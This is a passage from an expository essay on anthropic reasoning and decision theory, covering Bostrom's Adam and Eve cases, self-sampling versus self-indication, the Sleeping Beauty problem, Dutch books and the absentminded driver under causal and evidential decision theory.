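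A driver who uses thirding is indifferent at exactly the plan he would have made in the bar. Bostrom's chooser is indifferent at t = 0.001, where t is her probability of taking both boxes, but the best plan, judged before Predictor has studied her, is to take one box every time. If both predictors are infallible, she averages 1,000,000 − 999,000t dollars, so any randomising costs her money, and t = 0.001 costs her $999. The driver's calculation works because changing his plan affects his payoff only through what he does at each intersection, and thirding adds up those effects correctly. When the chooser changes her plan, she also changes what Predictor will have forecast, and CDT leaves that out.

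## Bostrom's Adam and Eve cases, 2001

In 2001, the year he published the Meta-Newcomb problem, Bostrom also published several cases in which a choice seems to change the odds of events it cannot influence, even though there is no predictor and no forgetting. The people choosing know their position, because they are the first two humans, but they don't know how many others will follow, which depends partly on what they do.

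Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, uses these cases to test what he calls the self-sampling assumption, the rule that an observer should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class. He here takes that class to include every intelligent observer who will ever have lived. The rule seems harmless in a case where a hundred prisoners each have their own cell, and 90 of the cells are painted blue on the outside and ten red. Each prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, and if they all bet on blue, 90 of them win.

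The same rule supports the doomsday argument. About 60 billion humans have lived so far. Suppose you give a 5% probability to a final total of 200 billion and 95% to a total of 200 trillion. A random human is a thousand times more likely to be the 60 billionth if the total is 200 billion, so your probability for that total should rise to 98%.

### The serpent's advice

Adam and Eve know that if Eve has a child, they will have to leave Eden, and their billions of descendants will cover the Earth with misery. A serpent tells them they can embrace without worrying. It argues that if Eve conceived, they would be the first two of billions of people, which would be an astonishing coincidence, whereas if she did not, they would be the only two people ever and their position would need no explanation.

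Suppose that an embrace leads to conception half the time and that two billion people would follow. If Eve conceives, a random person has about a one in a billion chance of being among the first two. If she does not, the chance is 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of conception is

(½ × 10⁻⁹) ÷ (½ × 10⁻⁹ + ½ × 1), or about one in a billion.

Eve may know everything there is to know about human fertility, and the answer stays the same.

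The self-indication assumption removes this effect. Under this rule, your own existence is evidence that many observers exist, so a hypothesis with twice as many observers gets twice the weight, other things being equal. This multiplies the weight of the crowded future by a billion relative to the empty one, and Eve's early position divides it by the same factor.

| | Eve conceives | Eve does not |
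|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a random person is one of the first two | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Probability by self-sampling | about 10⁻⁹ | almost 1 |
| Extra weight for the number of people | 10⁹ | 1 |
| Probability by self-indication | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Self-sampling is a relative of halfing, and self-indication of thirding.

### The deer and the card

In the second case, Lazy Adam, the couple have a foolproof way of producing a child. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary probability of such a deer is, say, one in 10,000. With two billion potential descendants, self-sampling reduces the probability that no deer will come to about one in 100,000, so Adam can put his feet up and wait. (To count on a deer ten mornings in a row, he would have to intend about 10⁴⁰ descendants.)

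The event can also be in the past. Adam shuffles a pack of cards, and later he and Eve resolve to have a child unless the top card is the queen of spades. By the same arithmetic, the chance that the top card is any other card is about one in 20 million, although the order of the pack was fixed before they thought of the plan.

*An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) extends these cases. Adam and Eve know pi to two decimal places and resolve to have a child unless the fifth decimal is a 7. Self-sampling should make them almost certain that this digit is a 7, even though it is a 9 and could not have been anything else.

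### What the two decision theories advise

Lazy Adam has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Adopting the plan is strong evidence that a deer will come, but it doesn't cause the deer to come. Suppose a morning's hunting lowers Adam's utility by 1 and exile lowers it by L, where L is much greater than 1.

| | A deer comes | No deer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the plan | 0 | −L |
| Do not adopt it | 0 | −1 |

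Bostrom does not work through this choice, but the usual formulas apply. Adam does at least as well without the plan whether or not a deer comes, so CDT rejects it however likely he thinks a deer is. EDT uses the probability of a deer given each act. Under the self-sampling assumption, that probability is nearly 1 if he adopts the plan and one in 10,000 if he does not, so EDT favours the plan as long as exile is less than about 100,000 times as bad as a morning's hunting.

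That assumes Adam cares only about himself. A one in 100,000 chance of two billion miserable descendants still means 20,000 of them on average. Planning for more descendants does not lower this average, because their probability falls as fast as their number rises. If Adam follows evidential decision theory and minds each descendant's misery as much as he minds a morning's hunting, he should get up and hunt.

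In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied the chooser, and most people who take one box leave with a million, but nothing connects Adam with the deer. A deer comes in one of every 10,000 equally likely ways his morning could go, with or without the plan. Someone who judged the plan by these odds beforehand would tell him to hunt, so the usual argument for EDT, that evidential agents end up richer, counts against it here. Under the self-indication assumption, the deer's probability stays at one in 10,000 even given the plan, and EDT rejects the plan too.

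Imagining thousands of real Edens side by side cannot test the plan. As *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* points out, the people in the other worlds would then belong to Adam's reference class. The paradox arises only if Adam is practically alone, because if most of those worlds fill up with billions of people, one more crowded world hardly changes how unusual he is, and even self-sampling gives him the ordinary odds.

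The serpent's case is more complicated because an embrace can cause conception. EDT again relies on the one-in-a-billion figure. CDT uses the probability that an embrace now would lead to conception. That probability is one half if the couple are sure they will abstain, since no crowd will follow in any case, and one in a billion if they are sure they will embrace. CDT can therefore recommend whichever act they already expect to perform.

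This assumes there is a fact about what an embrace would lead to. If conception is pure chance, CDT should use the chance, one half. John Leslie, a defender of the doomsday argument, thinks indeterminism also undermines the serpent's reasoning, because self-sampling works smoothly only if the relevant future is already practically settled. Bostrom disagrees, and adds that we can still judge the rule by what it would imply in a world known to be deterministic.

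### Whether Adam has a power

Bostrom denies that self-sampling gives Adam or anyone else reason to believe that Adam can summon deer by willing it. Adam's resolution indicates to him that a deer will appear but does not cause it to, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. An intelligent outsider who knew every other fact Adam knows, but did not belong to the reference class, would put the chance of a deer at one in 10,000.

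Bostrom also asks what would have happened if a real Adam had tried the plan. Following the philosopher David Lewis, he considers the possible world where Adam adopts the plan that is most like ours in its laws and its history up to that morning. In that world the deer are where they actually were, and none comes. We can say this because we know that many people were born after Adam, but Adam does not know that we will exist. If he did, he would have to assign probability zero to a deer coming, since under the plan we exist only if none comes.

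On Bostrom's account, Adam is rational but mistaken, and his mistake does not discredit self-sampling. The first two humans are in a highly unusual position, like the ten unlucky prisoners out of a hundred who are in red cells.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that this misses the objection. If a theory told people who feel lucky to be 90% confident of heads, the problem would be that they shouldn't be that confident, not that some of them would lose. The same is true of Adam. It is hard to see how Bostrom could defend the original rule against this, and he himself calls the advice to Adam and Eve deeply counterintuitive.

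In 2004 the physicist Milan Ćirković offered another defence, that Adam should expect never to get into this situation. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* compares this to the claim that a time traveller will somehow fail to kill his grandfather. The arithmetic partly supports the defence. Suppose that, before taking his early position into account, Adam is as likely to adopt the plan as not, and that he will have no children without it. Adopting the plan would almost always lead to a large population, so self-sampling cuts the probability that he will adopt it to about one in 10,000. But EDT uses the probability of the deer appearing given the plan, and given the plan the deer is still almost certain to appear. The defence also makes Adam's expectations about his own behaviour depend on its distant consequences, which is no less strange than the deer appearing.

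Bostrom makes a similar point about a plan that people might one day carry out. In 2100 a world government called UN++ learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of occurring, threatens human settlements. It resolves that for each burst that occurs, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans many times over. If it is certain to keep its word, self-sampling implies that the bursts will probably not happen. Bostrom replies that we should think it astronomically unlikely that such a government will carry out the plan.

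Bostrom says that non-causal theories favour the plan if the bursts are bad enough. CDT rejects it, unless one holds a theory of causation on which a long enough run of such coincidences would count as causation. In that case, a government that expects to adopt the plan has reason to think it can prevent the bursts, and so should adopt it, while a government that expects not to adopt it has no such reason. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, he describes this as the opposite of the Meta-Newcomb problem, where expecting to make a choice is a reason against it.

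### A reference class that changes

Bostrom's revision, in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, divides each observer's life into brief observer-moments. Under this revision, an observer should reason as if their present observer-moment were a random sample from all those in its reference class, and different moments may have different classes.

Bostrom's example starts with a fair coin toss. Heads creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard, while tails creates only one person, with a black beard. Each person spends an hour in the dark and an hour with the light on. When a man sees that his beard is black, the probability he should give to heads depends on which observer-moments are classed together. If all observer-moments form one class, those in which someone knows he has a black beard make up a quarter of the class after heads and half after tails, so heads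 has probability 1/3. If those moments form a class of their own, they make up the whole class after either result, so heads keeps its probability of 1/2.

Adam can avoid the conclusion in the same way. People born later know how his morning turned out, so their observer-moments differ relevantly from his. If he leaves them out of his reference class, being early is no longer a coincidence, and he should expect to have to hunt.

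This conflicts with conditionalization, the principle that someone who learns a fact should adopt the probabilities he had already assigned conditional on that fact. In the dark, the man would have assigned tails a probability of 2/3 conditional on his beard being black. When he learns that it is black, he assigns tails 1/2. Bostrom argues that this change is permissible because the man has also lost a piece of knowledge, namely that his present moment is one of ignorance about his beard. Halpern's halfing driver also violates conditionalization when he reads a road sign.

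Adam also cannot use the narrowest reference class, which includes only moments he could not tell apart from his own. Suppose three people are in three rooms. One theory is that two have black beards and one has a white beard, and a rival theory is that one has a black beard and two have white beards. Finding that your own beard is black should raise the probability of the first theory from 1/2 to 2/3, but with the narrowest class it stays at 1/2. In a universe so large that somebody makes every possible observation, no observation could then be evidence against any theory.

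Between these limits, Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class will remain partly subjective. He does not think it irrational to keep the universal class and accept what follows for Adam. His revision shows that someone who reasons by self-sampling need not expect the deer, but much of the case for drawing the class that way is that it avoids this prediction.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* objects that restricting the reference class ignores ordinary probabilistic reasoning. It imagines an Adam who does not yet know who he is or what year it is. He wonders whether the first human has enough descendants to bring the total population to ten billion, or has none. If he gives both possibilities equal weight and then learns that he is the first human, he seems to have strong evidence for the small population, because it guaranteed that he would be first.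 Bostrom can block this step only by denying, as he does for the man with the beard, that Adam must keep the probabilities he would have given on the supposition that he was first. The dispute is therefore about whether learning one's position is like learning any other fact.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Self-indication gives Adam sensible advice without any adjustment of reference classes. Bostrom rejects it because of what it implies for people who do not know their place in the sequence. In his example, physicists have narrowed the field to two theories that their evidence supports equally. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers under the first theory and a trillion trillion trillion under the second. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them that the experiment is unnecessary, because self-indication already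 makes the second theory a trillion times more likely.

Another of Bostrom's cases illustrates the trade-off between the two assumptions. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person in each of 99 more cells. Otherwise it stops.

| Probability of heads | Before seeing the cell's number | After seeing that it is cell 1 |
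|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| Self-indication | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Each rule leads to extreme confidence about the outcome of a fair coin toss at one of the two stages. Adam and Eve are like the person who has seen the number, and the philosopher is like the person who has not.

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Ken Olum defends self-indication by arguing that one should treat possible observers like actual ones. One is then more likely to exist at all if one's species is long-lived, which cancels the doomsday argument. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, finds several arguments for self-indication flawed or inconclusive. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, reply that Olum's defence fails, but that one can reject both the doomsday argument and self-indication. Carlsmith (2021), in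 *SIA > SSA, part 4*, sides with the presumptuous philosopher, the character in Bostrom's thought experiment against self-indication.

The philosopher's confidence is a serious problem for self-indication, but Adam's seems worse. He knows the chance of a deer and abandons it because of what he intends to do if none comes, whereas the physicists have no known chance for her to contradict. But self-indication overrides a known chance in the machine's case, so this comparison is not enough to defend it. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) sets the probabilities aside and focuses directly on finding the correct decision, using a method that resembles EDT more than CDT.

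## Which beliefs fit which decision rule, 2000–2022

Self-sampling and self-indication differ on what a person can learn about a coin toss from her position, and halfing and thirding differ in much the same way. Philosophers have mostly argued about halfing and thirding through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. All her wakings feel alike, and she knows the whole arrangement. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads?

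Elga's answer was 1/3. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin after Monday's waking. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because she cannot tell them apart. The three possible wakings therefore have probability 1/3 each. David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking.

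Piccione and Rubinstein had already published a problem with this structure in 1997, the one in which chance sends a player down a branch with either one decision point or two. The short branch corresponds to heads and the long one to tails, so thirding gives Elga's answer and halfing gives Lewis's. The only difference is that their player reaches the second point by choosing to go on, whereas Beauty wakes on Tuesday after tails whatever she does. Her beliefs therefore don't depend on her plan, which makes her case simpler than the driver's.

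Lewis and the halfing rule give different probabilities for heads if someone tells Beauty that it is Monday. Lewis removes Tuesday and rescales, so his probability for heads rises to 2/3. Under the halfing rule, each course of events keeps the probability it had on Sunday, so heads stays at 1/2, and for this reason the rule was later named "double halfing".

The dispute continues in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026), in which Beauty dreams. Her probability for heads is 1/2 while she dreams and falls below 1/2 when she learns that the researchers have woken her today. Being woken is evidence against heads, because after heads she would sleep through Tuesday.

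### Bets at every waking

One way to test a belief is to see what happens to someone who bets on it. Suppose that at every waking Beauty can accept a bet that gains her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. Piccione and Rubinstein made this offer to the player in their example. A halfer values it at ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1 = $0.05, so she accepts. But after tails she accepts twice, and judged from Sunday her habit is worth

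½ × 1.10 − ½ × 2 = −$0.45.

A thirder values the bet at ⅓ × 1.10 − ⅔ × 1 = −$0.30 and declines.

The halfer loses on average here, but she still wins if the coin lands heads. In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock found a set of bets that costs her money either way. A set of bets that someone would accept one by one, but that together guarantee a loss, is known as a Dutch book. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives Hitchcock's bets with these figures:

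| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: a bet on tails | −15 | +15 |
| Monday: a bet on heads | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday: a bet on heads | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

The halfer considers each bet exactly fair, and slightly better terms would make her eager to accept them all.

Both arguments assume that she reasons causally and so takes her choice to affect only the bet in front of her. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed this out in 2008, building on an earlier observation by Frank Arntzenius. An evidential halfer expects to do at the other waking whatever she does at this one. She declines Hitchcock's second bet because she counts a loss of 20 after tails against a gain of 10 after heads. In Piccione and Rubinstein's case, she counts both $1 losses and gets −$0.45, the same figure she would have calculated on Sunday. On this diagnosis, a halfer is vulnerable to the money pump only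 if she also follows CDT.

Draper and Pust gave a different Dutch book against Lewis, in which someone tells Beauty on Monday what day it is. For example, on Sunday she pays 15 for a ticket worth 30 if the coin lands tails. On Monday, her probability for heads rises to 2/3, so she pays 20 for a ticket worth 30 if the coin landed heads. She has spent 35 and will collect 30. Evidential reasoning doesn't help her, because she buys each ticket exactly once. A double halfer avoids this loss because she still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Monday and won't pay 20 for the second ticket.

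A bookie who knows more than his customer can beat anyone, so these arguments need a rule of fair play. Hitchcock illustrated this with a pair of bets that a thirder would accept. On Sunday the bookie sells Beauty a bet on heads for 15, and on Monday, but never on Tuesday, he sells her a bet on tails for 20. Each pays 30, so she loses 5 whatever happens. But he can do this only because he knows what day it is. If Beauty knows that he comes only on Mondays, she can infer the day from his arrival, so her probability for tails drops to 1/2 and she refuses the second bet. Hitchcock requires a fair bookie to sleep, wake and forget along with her, and his bets against the causal halfer meet that requirement.

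Halfers can respond by blaming the decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing and argues that CDT is unsuitable for Beauty's situation. A post on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, argues that a halfer who is open to such bets need not be irrational. The first defence has some force, since even a two-boxer has to explain why Beauty should ignore a second bet that she is practically certain to accept. But it makes halfing depend on whether EDT can be defended.

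### Two corrections that cancel, and one that doesn't

In 2010 the philosopher R. A. Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books, in Beauty's case and in variants of it. Suppose outcome w has probability P(w) on Sunday and leads to n(w) wakings, and accepting a bet once in that outcome gains x(w). Accepting at every waking is then worth, judged from Sunday,

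the sum over all outcomes of P(w) × n(w) × x(w).

A causal thirder multiplies each outcome's probability by n(w) and counts the gain x(w) once. An evidential halfer leaves the probability unchanged and multiplies the gain by n(w). Both therefore accept a bet exactly when the sum, over all outcomes, of the original probability times n(w) times x(w) is positive. A causal halfer doesn't multiply by n(w) at all, and an evidential thirder multiplies by it twice.

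The effect is easy to see if the loss after tails stays at $1 per waking and the prize for heads varies. The smallest prizes the four would accept follow from the same reasoning as Briggs's proof, though they do not appear in it.

| | Break-even prize for heads |
|---|---|
| Judged from Sunday | $2 |
| Causal thirder | $2 |
| Evidential halfer | $2 |
| Causal halfer | $1 |
| Evidential thirder | $4 |

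The evidential thirder is too cautious about this bet. She refuses it when the prize is $3, although accepting it at every waking would earn her 50 cents on average. Briggs gives a Dutch book against her too.

As Conitzer notes, a causal thirder might say that the evidential halfer makes two mistakes that happen to cancel, giving too little weight to outcomes with many wakings and then counting her act too often in them. The evidential halfer can make the reverse complaint, so the betting results don't favour either safe pair.

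Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking, which is not true in Michael Titelbaum's variant, Technicolor Beauty. A separate coin decides whether Beauty's piece of paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the other way round. Suppose she wakes and sees red. Three possibilities remain: heads with red on Monday, tails with red on Monday, and tails with red on Tuesday. All three were equally likely on Sunday, and each contains just one red waking, so a halfer now gives heads a probability of 1/3. Her belief about the original coin has changed because of a colour that has nothing to do with it, and Briggs counts this instability against halfing. John Pittard has suggested that halfers should find a reading of their rule that keeps heads at 1/2, and Conitzer sketches one without arguing for it.

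The colours also remove the evidential halfer's protection. If she accepts a bet on seeing red, she would presumably accept it on seeing blue. She now has a thirder's probabilities and still counts both bets. Conitzer turns this into a Dutch book, using a case in which halfers and thirders should agree on the probabilities. Beauty always wakes twice. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and a second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday she can buy a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. When she wakes, only in a white or black room, she can buy a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite of Monday's colour.

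| | Second coin says grey | Second coin says opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everyone should take the first bet, which is worth 1 on average. When Beauty wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain, and in two of them the second coin came up "opposite". A causal reasoner values the second bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and declines it. An evidential reasoner expects to accept in the black room as well, so she values it at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4 and accepts. She also accepts in a black room, so she is certain to lose 2 across all her bets.

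Her mistake is to judge the bet from a biased sample of possibilities. In the white room, she credits her decision with what it would earn in a black room, but seeing white has ruled out the only possibility in which a black-room bet loses, black on Monday and grey on Tuesday. Similarly, EDT departs from the best plan when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, because the chooser has seen something that rules out a possibility her plan had to cover.

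An evidential reasoner could avoid the loss by refusing to treat a choice in a white room as evidence about a choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this highly unappealing. If we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. The story can include a brain scan showing that the colour of the room does not influence Beauty's decision. The loss also arises without forgetting. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who think alike, share a bank account and wake in separate rooms, one white and one black. They lose money in the same way. He admits that a sure loss for a pair is weaker evidence about anyone's rationality than a sure loss for one person.

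### When the payoffs interact

What Beauty gains from one bet doesn't depend on whether she accepts another. In a second paper, *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), Conitzer calls a game additive if its payoffs are independent in this way and her actions don't affect how often she wakes or what she sees when she does. He proves that a causal thirder maximises her ex ante payoff in every additive game, whatever colours or other signs she sees. This works because each waking contributes to the ex ante payoff in proportion to the probability of the coin result that leads to it, and thirding weights the wakings in the same proportions.

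A causal halfer can choose the option with the lower average payoff even in the standard case. Suppose pressing Left pays 3 at a waking after heads, pressing Right pays 2 at each waking after tails, and the other presses pay nothing. She values Left at 3/2 and Right at 1, so she presses Left. Over the whole experiment, pressing Left at every waking averages 3/2, while pressing Right at every waking averages 2.

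Outside additive games, thirders can look worse. In a 2013 example by James Shaw, Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails. After heads, pressing Left pays $400 and pressing Right pays $200. After tails, pressing Left every time pays $100 and pressing Right every time pays $200. If she mixes them, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right. Always pressing Left therefore pays $250 on average, and always pressing Right pays $200. She can't randomise, and she is sure that she acts the same way on all the other days. A causal thirder who expects to press Left on the other days values Left at $160 and Right at $180. If she expects to press Right on the other days, she values them at $180 and $200. She presses Right in both cases, and earns $50 less on average than if she always pressed Left.

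Conitzer answers with a game that has no coin toss. Beauty always wakes three times. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. If she again assumes that her other two presses are alike, pressing Right now always looks better. It raises her total from $200 to $300 if the other two are Left, and from nothing to $100 if they are Right. So a causal Beauty presses Right every time and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have earned her $200. Nobody disputes her beliefs, which give each day probability 1/3. She earns less because she cannot coordinate her choices across the three days.

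He then adds a coin toss that gives a 1% chance of a different game, which pays $100 for each press of Left. A Beauty who mistakenly thinks this game has a 99% chance always presses Left and does better than one with the right probabilities. Payoffs are therefore an unreliable test of beliefs when the agent's choices interact, so Shaw's game doesn't show that thirders are wrong about the coin.

### The driver under all four pairs

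The driver's game is not additive, because he reaches the second intersection only if he continues at the first. Two beliefs and two decision theories still make four ways for him to reason. CDT lets him choose for this intersection and holds the other visit fixed. EDT lets his choice count at both, including one he may already have passed. (The review that led him to continue with probability 4/9 was neither of these. It carried his new choice forward to the next intersection but not back to the last one.)

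*CDT with thirding.* This is the multiself test, and the only plan that passes is p = 2/3.

*EDT with halfing.* He values each plan at 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar, and chooses p = 2/3.

A driver who combines EDT with thirding maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), as Milano and Perea recommend, and chooses p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.528. He gives too little weight to trips that end in the disastrous area, so he exits too readily.

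*CDT with halfing.* His probability of being at the first intersection is 1 − p/2. Exiting is then worth 4 × p/2 = 2p. Continuing is worth

(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) + p/2 = 4 − 4.5p + 1.5p².

Continuing and exiting have equal expected value for the driver at p = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743. He prefers to continue when p is lower and to exit when it is higher. Halfing makes him continue too often because it gives too little weight to the second intersection, where exiting gets him home.

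| | p | Value at an intersection | Average per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 0.667 | 1.600 | 1.333 |
| EDT with halfing | 0.667 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| CDT with halfing | 0.743 | 1.485 | 1.316 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.528 | 1.670 | 1.275 |

Only the last column measures what the driver earns, and the plan with the highest value at an intersection earns the least. The mismatched pairs would lower his earnings surprisingly little, from 1,200 to about 1,184 or 1,148 over 900 trips.

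The row for CDT with halfing is less secure than the others. Schwarz finds the same tie at 0.743 but does not treat it as a plan, and the average of 1.316 is not in his paper. The calculation above uses the true odds of the driver's coin at the first intersection, which Schwarz argues a halfer cannot do. If the halfer's overall probability that the coin sends him on is b, then on the supposition that he is at the first intersection it must be b/(2 − b), which is lower. With b = 0.743 it is only 0.591. Exiting and continuing for certain each still seem to be worth 1.485, but tossing the coin seems to be worth only 1.316, so he would rather do either than toss it, and no plan is stable on this version of causal halfing.

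In a 2008 draft, Schwarz nevertheless concludes that the driver had "better be a halfer". He suggests that even under CDT, the driver should vary his choice at both intersections together, since he is certain to choose alike at each. This restores the expected payoff 4p − 3p² and the original plan, but the reasoning is no longer causal, because turning at one intersection does not make the driver turn at the other. Schwarz has therefore shown that halfing suits an evidential driver, for whom it keeps both the plan and its value constant, but not that it suits a causal one.

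### Why the best plan always passes

The agreement between the two matched pairs is not a coincidence of the driver's payoffs. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved general results about both pairs in 2022, and *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves them again. The central one concerns what happens if the planner slightly raises the probability of an action a wherever the agent meets an information set I:

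rate of change of the ex ante payoff = expected number of visits to I × value of taking a just once, by CDT with thirding.

Like Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 3, the equation holds because a very small change in the plan hardly ever affects two visits in the same course of events.

A strategy therefore passes CDT with thirding exactly when no small shift of probability towards any action raises the ex ante payoff to first order, that is, by an amount roughly proportional to the size of the shift. The best plan always passes, because any shift that raised its payoff would produce a better plan. Proposition 3 already established this, and the equation also shows exactly which other strategies pass.

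In a draft footnote, Schwarz claims that if the first exit also leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1, no plan passes Aumann, Hart and Perry's version of the test. The general theorem rules this out. The ex ante expected payoff becomes 1 + 3p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/2. If a driver following that plan assigns credences by thirding, exiting and continuing both have an expected payoff of 2, so the plan passes.

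The condition covers only first-order changes, so inferior plans can satisfy it too. Conitzer's game of three wakings is an example if Beauty can randomise. If she presses Right with probability r, her ex ante payoff in dollars is 200 + 300r − 1,200r² + 800r³. Its slope is three times what she gains by pressing Right instead of Left at just one waking, because she wakes three times. These figures are not in his paper.

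| r | Ex ante payoff | Passes CDT with thirding | Passes EDT with halfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.146 | $220.71 | yes | yes |
| 0.854 | $79.29 | yes | no |
| 1 | $100 | yes | no |

At r = 0.854 the slope is zero because the payoff is at its lowest. At r = 1 the slope is positive, but an agent who always presses Right cannot press it more often. A causal thirder who is used to pressing Right therefore finds no reason to stop. An evidential halfer does find a reason, because she compares whole plans for the information set and sees that r = 0.146 is better.

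EDT with halfing is therefore the stricter test. Every plan that passes it also passes CDT with thirding, but an inferior plan can pass it too if the game has more than one information set. In the main example of *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, a player gets 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X. She gets 1 for going right straight away and then choosing Y, and nothing otherwise. She cannot tell the first two choices apart, but the choice between X and Y belongs to a separate information set. The plan "right, then Y" gives her 1 and passes. If she changes only her choice between X and Y, she gets nothing, and if she goes left more often while still planning on Y, she gets less than 1 on average. To do better, she has to change both at once, for example by tossing a fair coin at each choice between left and right and then choosing X, which gives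 her 5/4 on average.

The result for EDT depends on a restriction in the definition, which lets a choice count as evidence about other visits to the same information set but not about choices in any other set. In the coloured rooms, white and black are separate information sets, so an evidential reasoner who obeys the restriction values the second bet at −2 and declines it. Conitzer, a coauthor of the paper, had called this escape unappealing in 2015. The restriction is reasonable as a mathematical definition, because it states clearly what the agent takes her choice to settle. It is harder to defend as an account of evidence, since an agent who expects to act alike in the two rooms cannot stop expecting it just because the theorem requires her to.

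### Choosing a rule without asking where one is

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed leaving self-locating beliefs out of the decision. Under his updateless decision theory, an agent compares policies, which assign an action or a probability of acting to everything it might observe. It judges each policy by the probabilities it had before observing anything, and follows the best one. At an intersection, the driver maximises 4p − 3p² without first deciding how likely he is to be at the first exit. Beauty declines the bet of $1.10 against $1, because a policy of accepting it loses $0.45 on average. In the coloured rooms, she also declines the second bet, because a policy of accepting it loses 3 on average if it covers both colours and 1.5 if it covers one.

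Policy choice also works in cases where the matched pairs have problems. A driver without a coin has no plan that passes CDT with thirding, but his best policy is still to continue. The player who has settled on "right, then Y" can see that another policy is worth 5/4, because she can change both parts at once. The three methods agree about the driver's coin and about simple bets, but they are not equivalent, since only policy choice selects the best plan by definition.

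The main objection to policy choice is that its definition assumes what was to be shown. The puzzle was whether an agent who acts on its beliefs from inside the problem can reach the plan it would have made beforehand. Policy choice tells the agent to follow that plan without deriving it from those beliefs. Conitzer describes how someone might resist the assumption by arguing that once Beauty is awake, perhaps she should stop caring about her ex ante payoff and maximise her expected payoff given her current beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein's two principles of rationality conflict at this point, and policy choice drops the second.

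The theorem weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. A causal thirder can see from inside the problem that she has no reason to abandon the best plan, so following it doesn't require her to act against her own judgement. But if there are several plans she would have no reason to abandon, she still needs a reason to start with the best one, and comparing policies provides one.

In *Anthropic decision theory tech report*, Armstrong applies a related theory to Sleeping Beauty and makes a more modest claim for it. He argues only that agents who follow it can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. This avoids the charge of circularity, because anyone who wants those gains has a reason to adopt the theory.

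The claim is weaker for an agent who doesn't care about the total. Conitzer imagines a myopic Beauty who receives chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the present day. If she knows that she will wake on both days but get chocolate only on Tuesday, she hopes that today is Tuesday. When the earlier bet is offered in chocolate, with 1.1 pieces gained after heads and one lost after tails, a halfer accepts and a thirder declines. They still disagree under EDT because neither cares what happens at the other waking. A combined loss over the two days wouldn't matter to either of them, so the bet can't show that the halfer is wrong.

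## Absentminded drivers in the laboratory, 2002–2014

Halfing, thirding and the decision theories that go with them describe what a consistent reasoner would do in the driver's position. Several economists have put real people in that position to see whether they abandon their plans. This is difficult because someone who has to decide twice will normally remember the first decision when making the second.

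Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot make anyone absentminded. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, say that Huck and Müller mention drugging the subjects as one way to do it, and themselves add hypnosis and "a series of swift blows to the head". In actual experiments, economists have either put a different person at each exit or given one person so many similar decisions that she cannot keep them apart.

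### Two people for one driver

In a 2002 paper, Huck and Müller tested Gilboa's version of the problem, in which two agents with identical payoffs replace the driver. They assigned the two exits to the players at random. Neither player knew which exit was hers or whether her partner had already decided.

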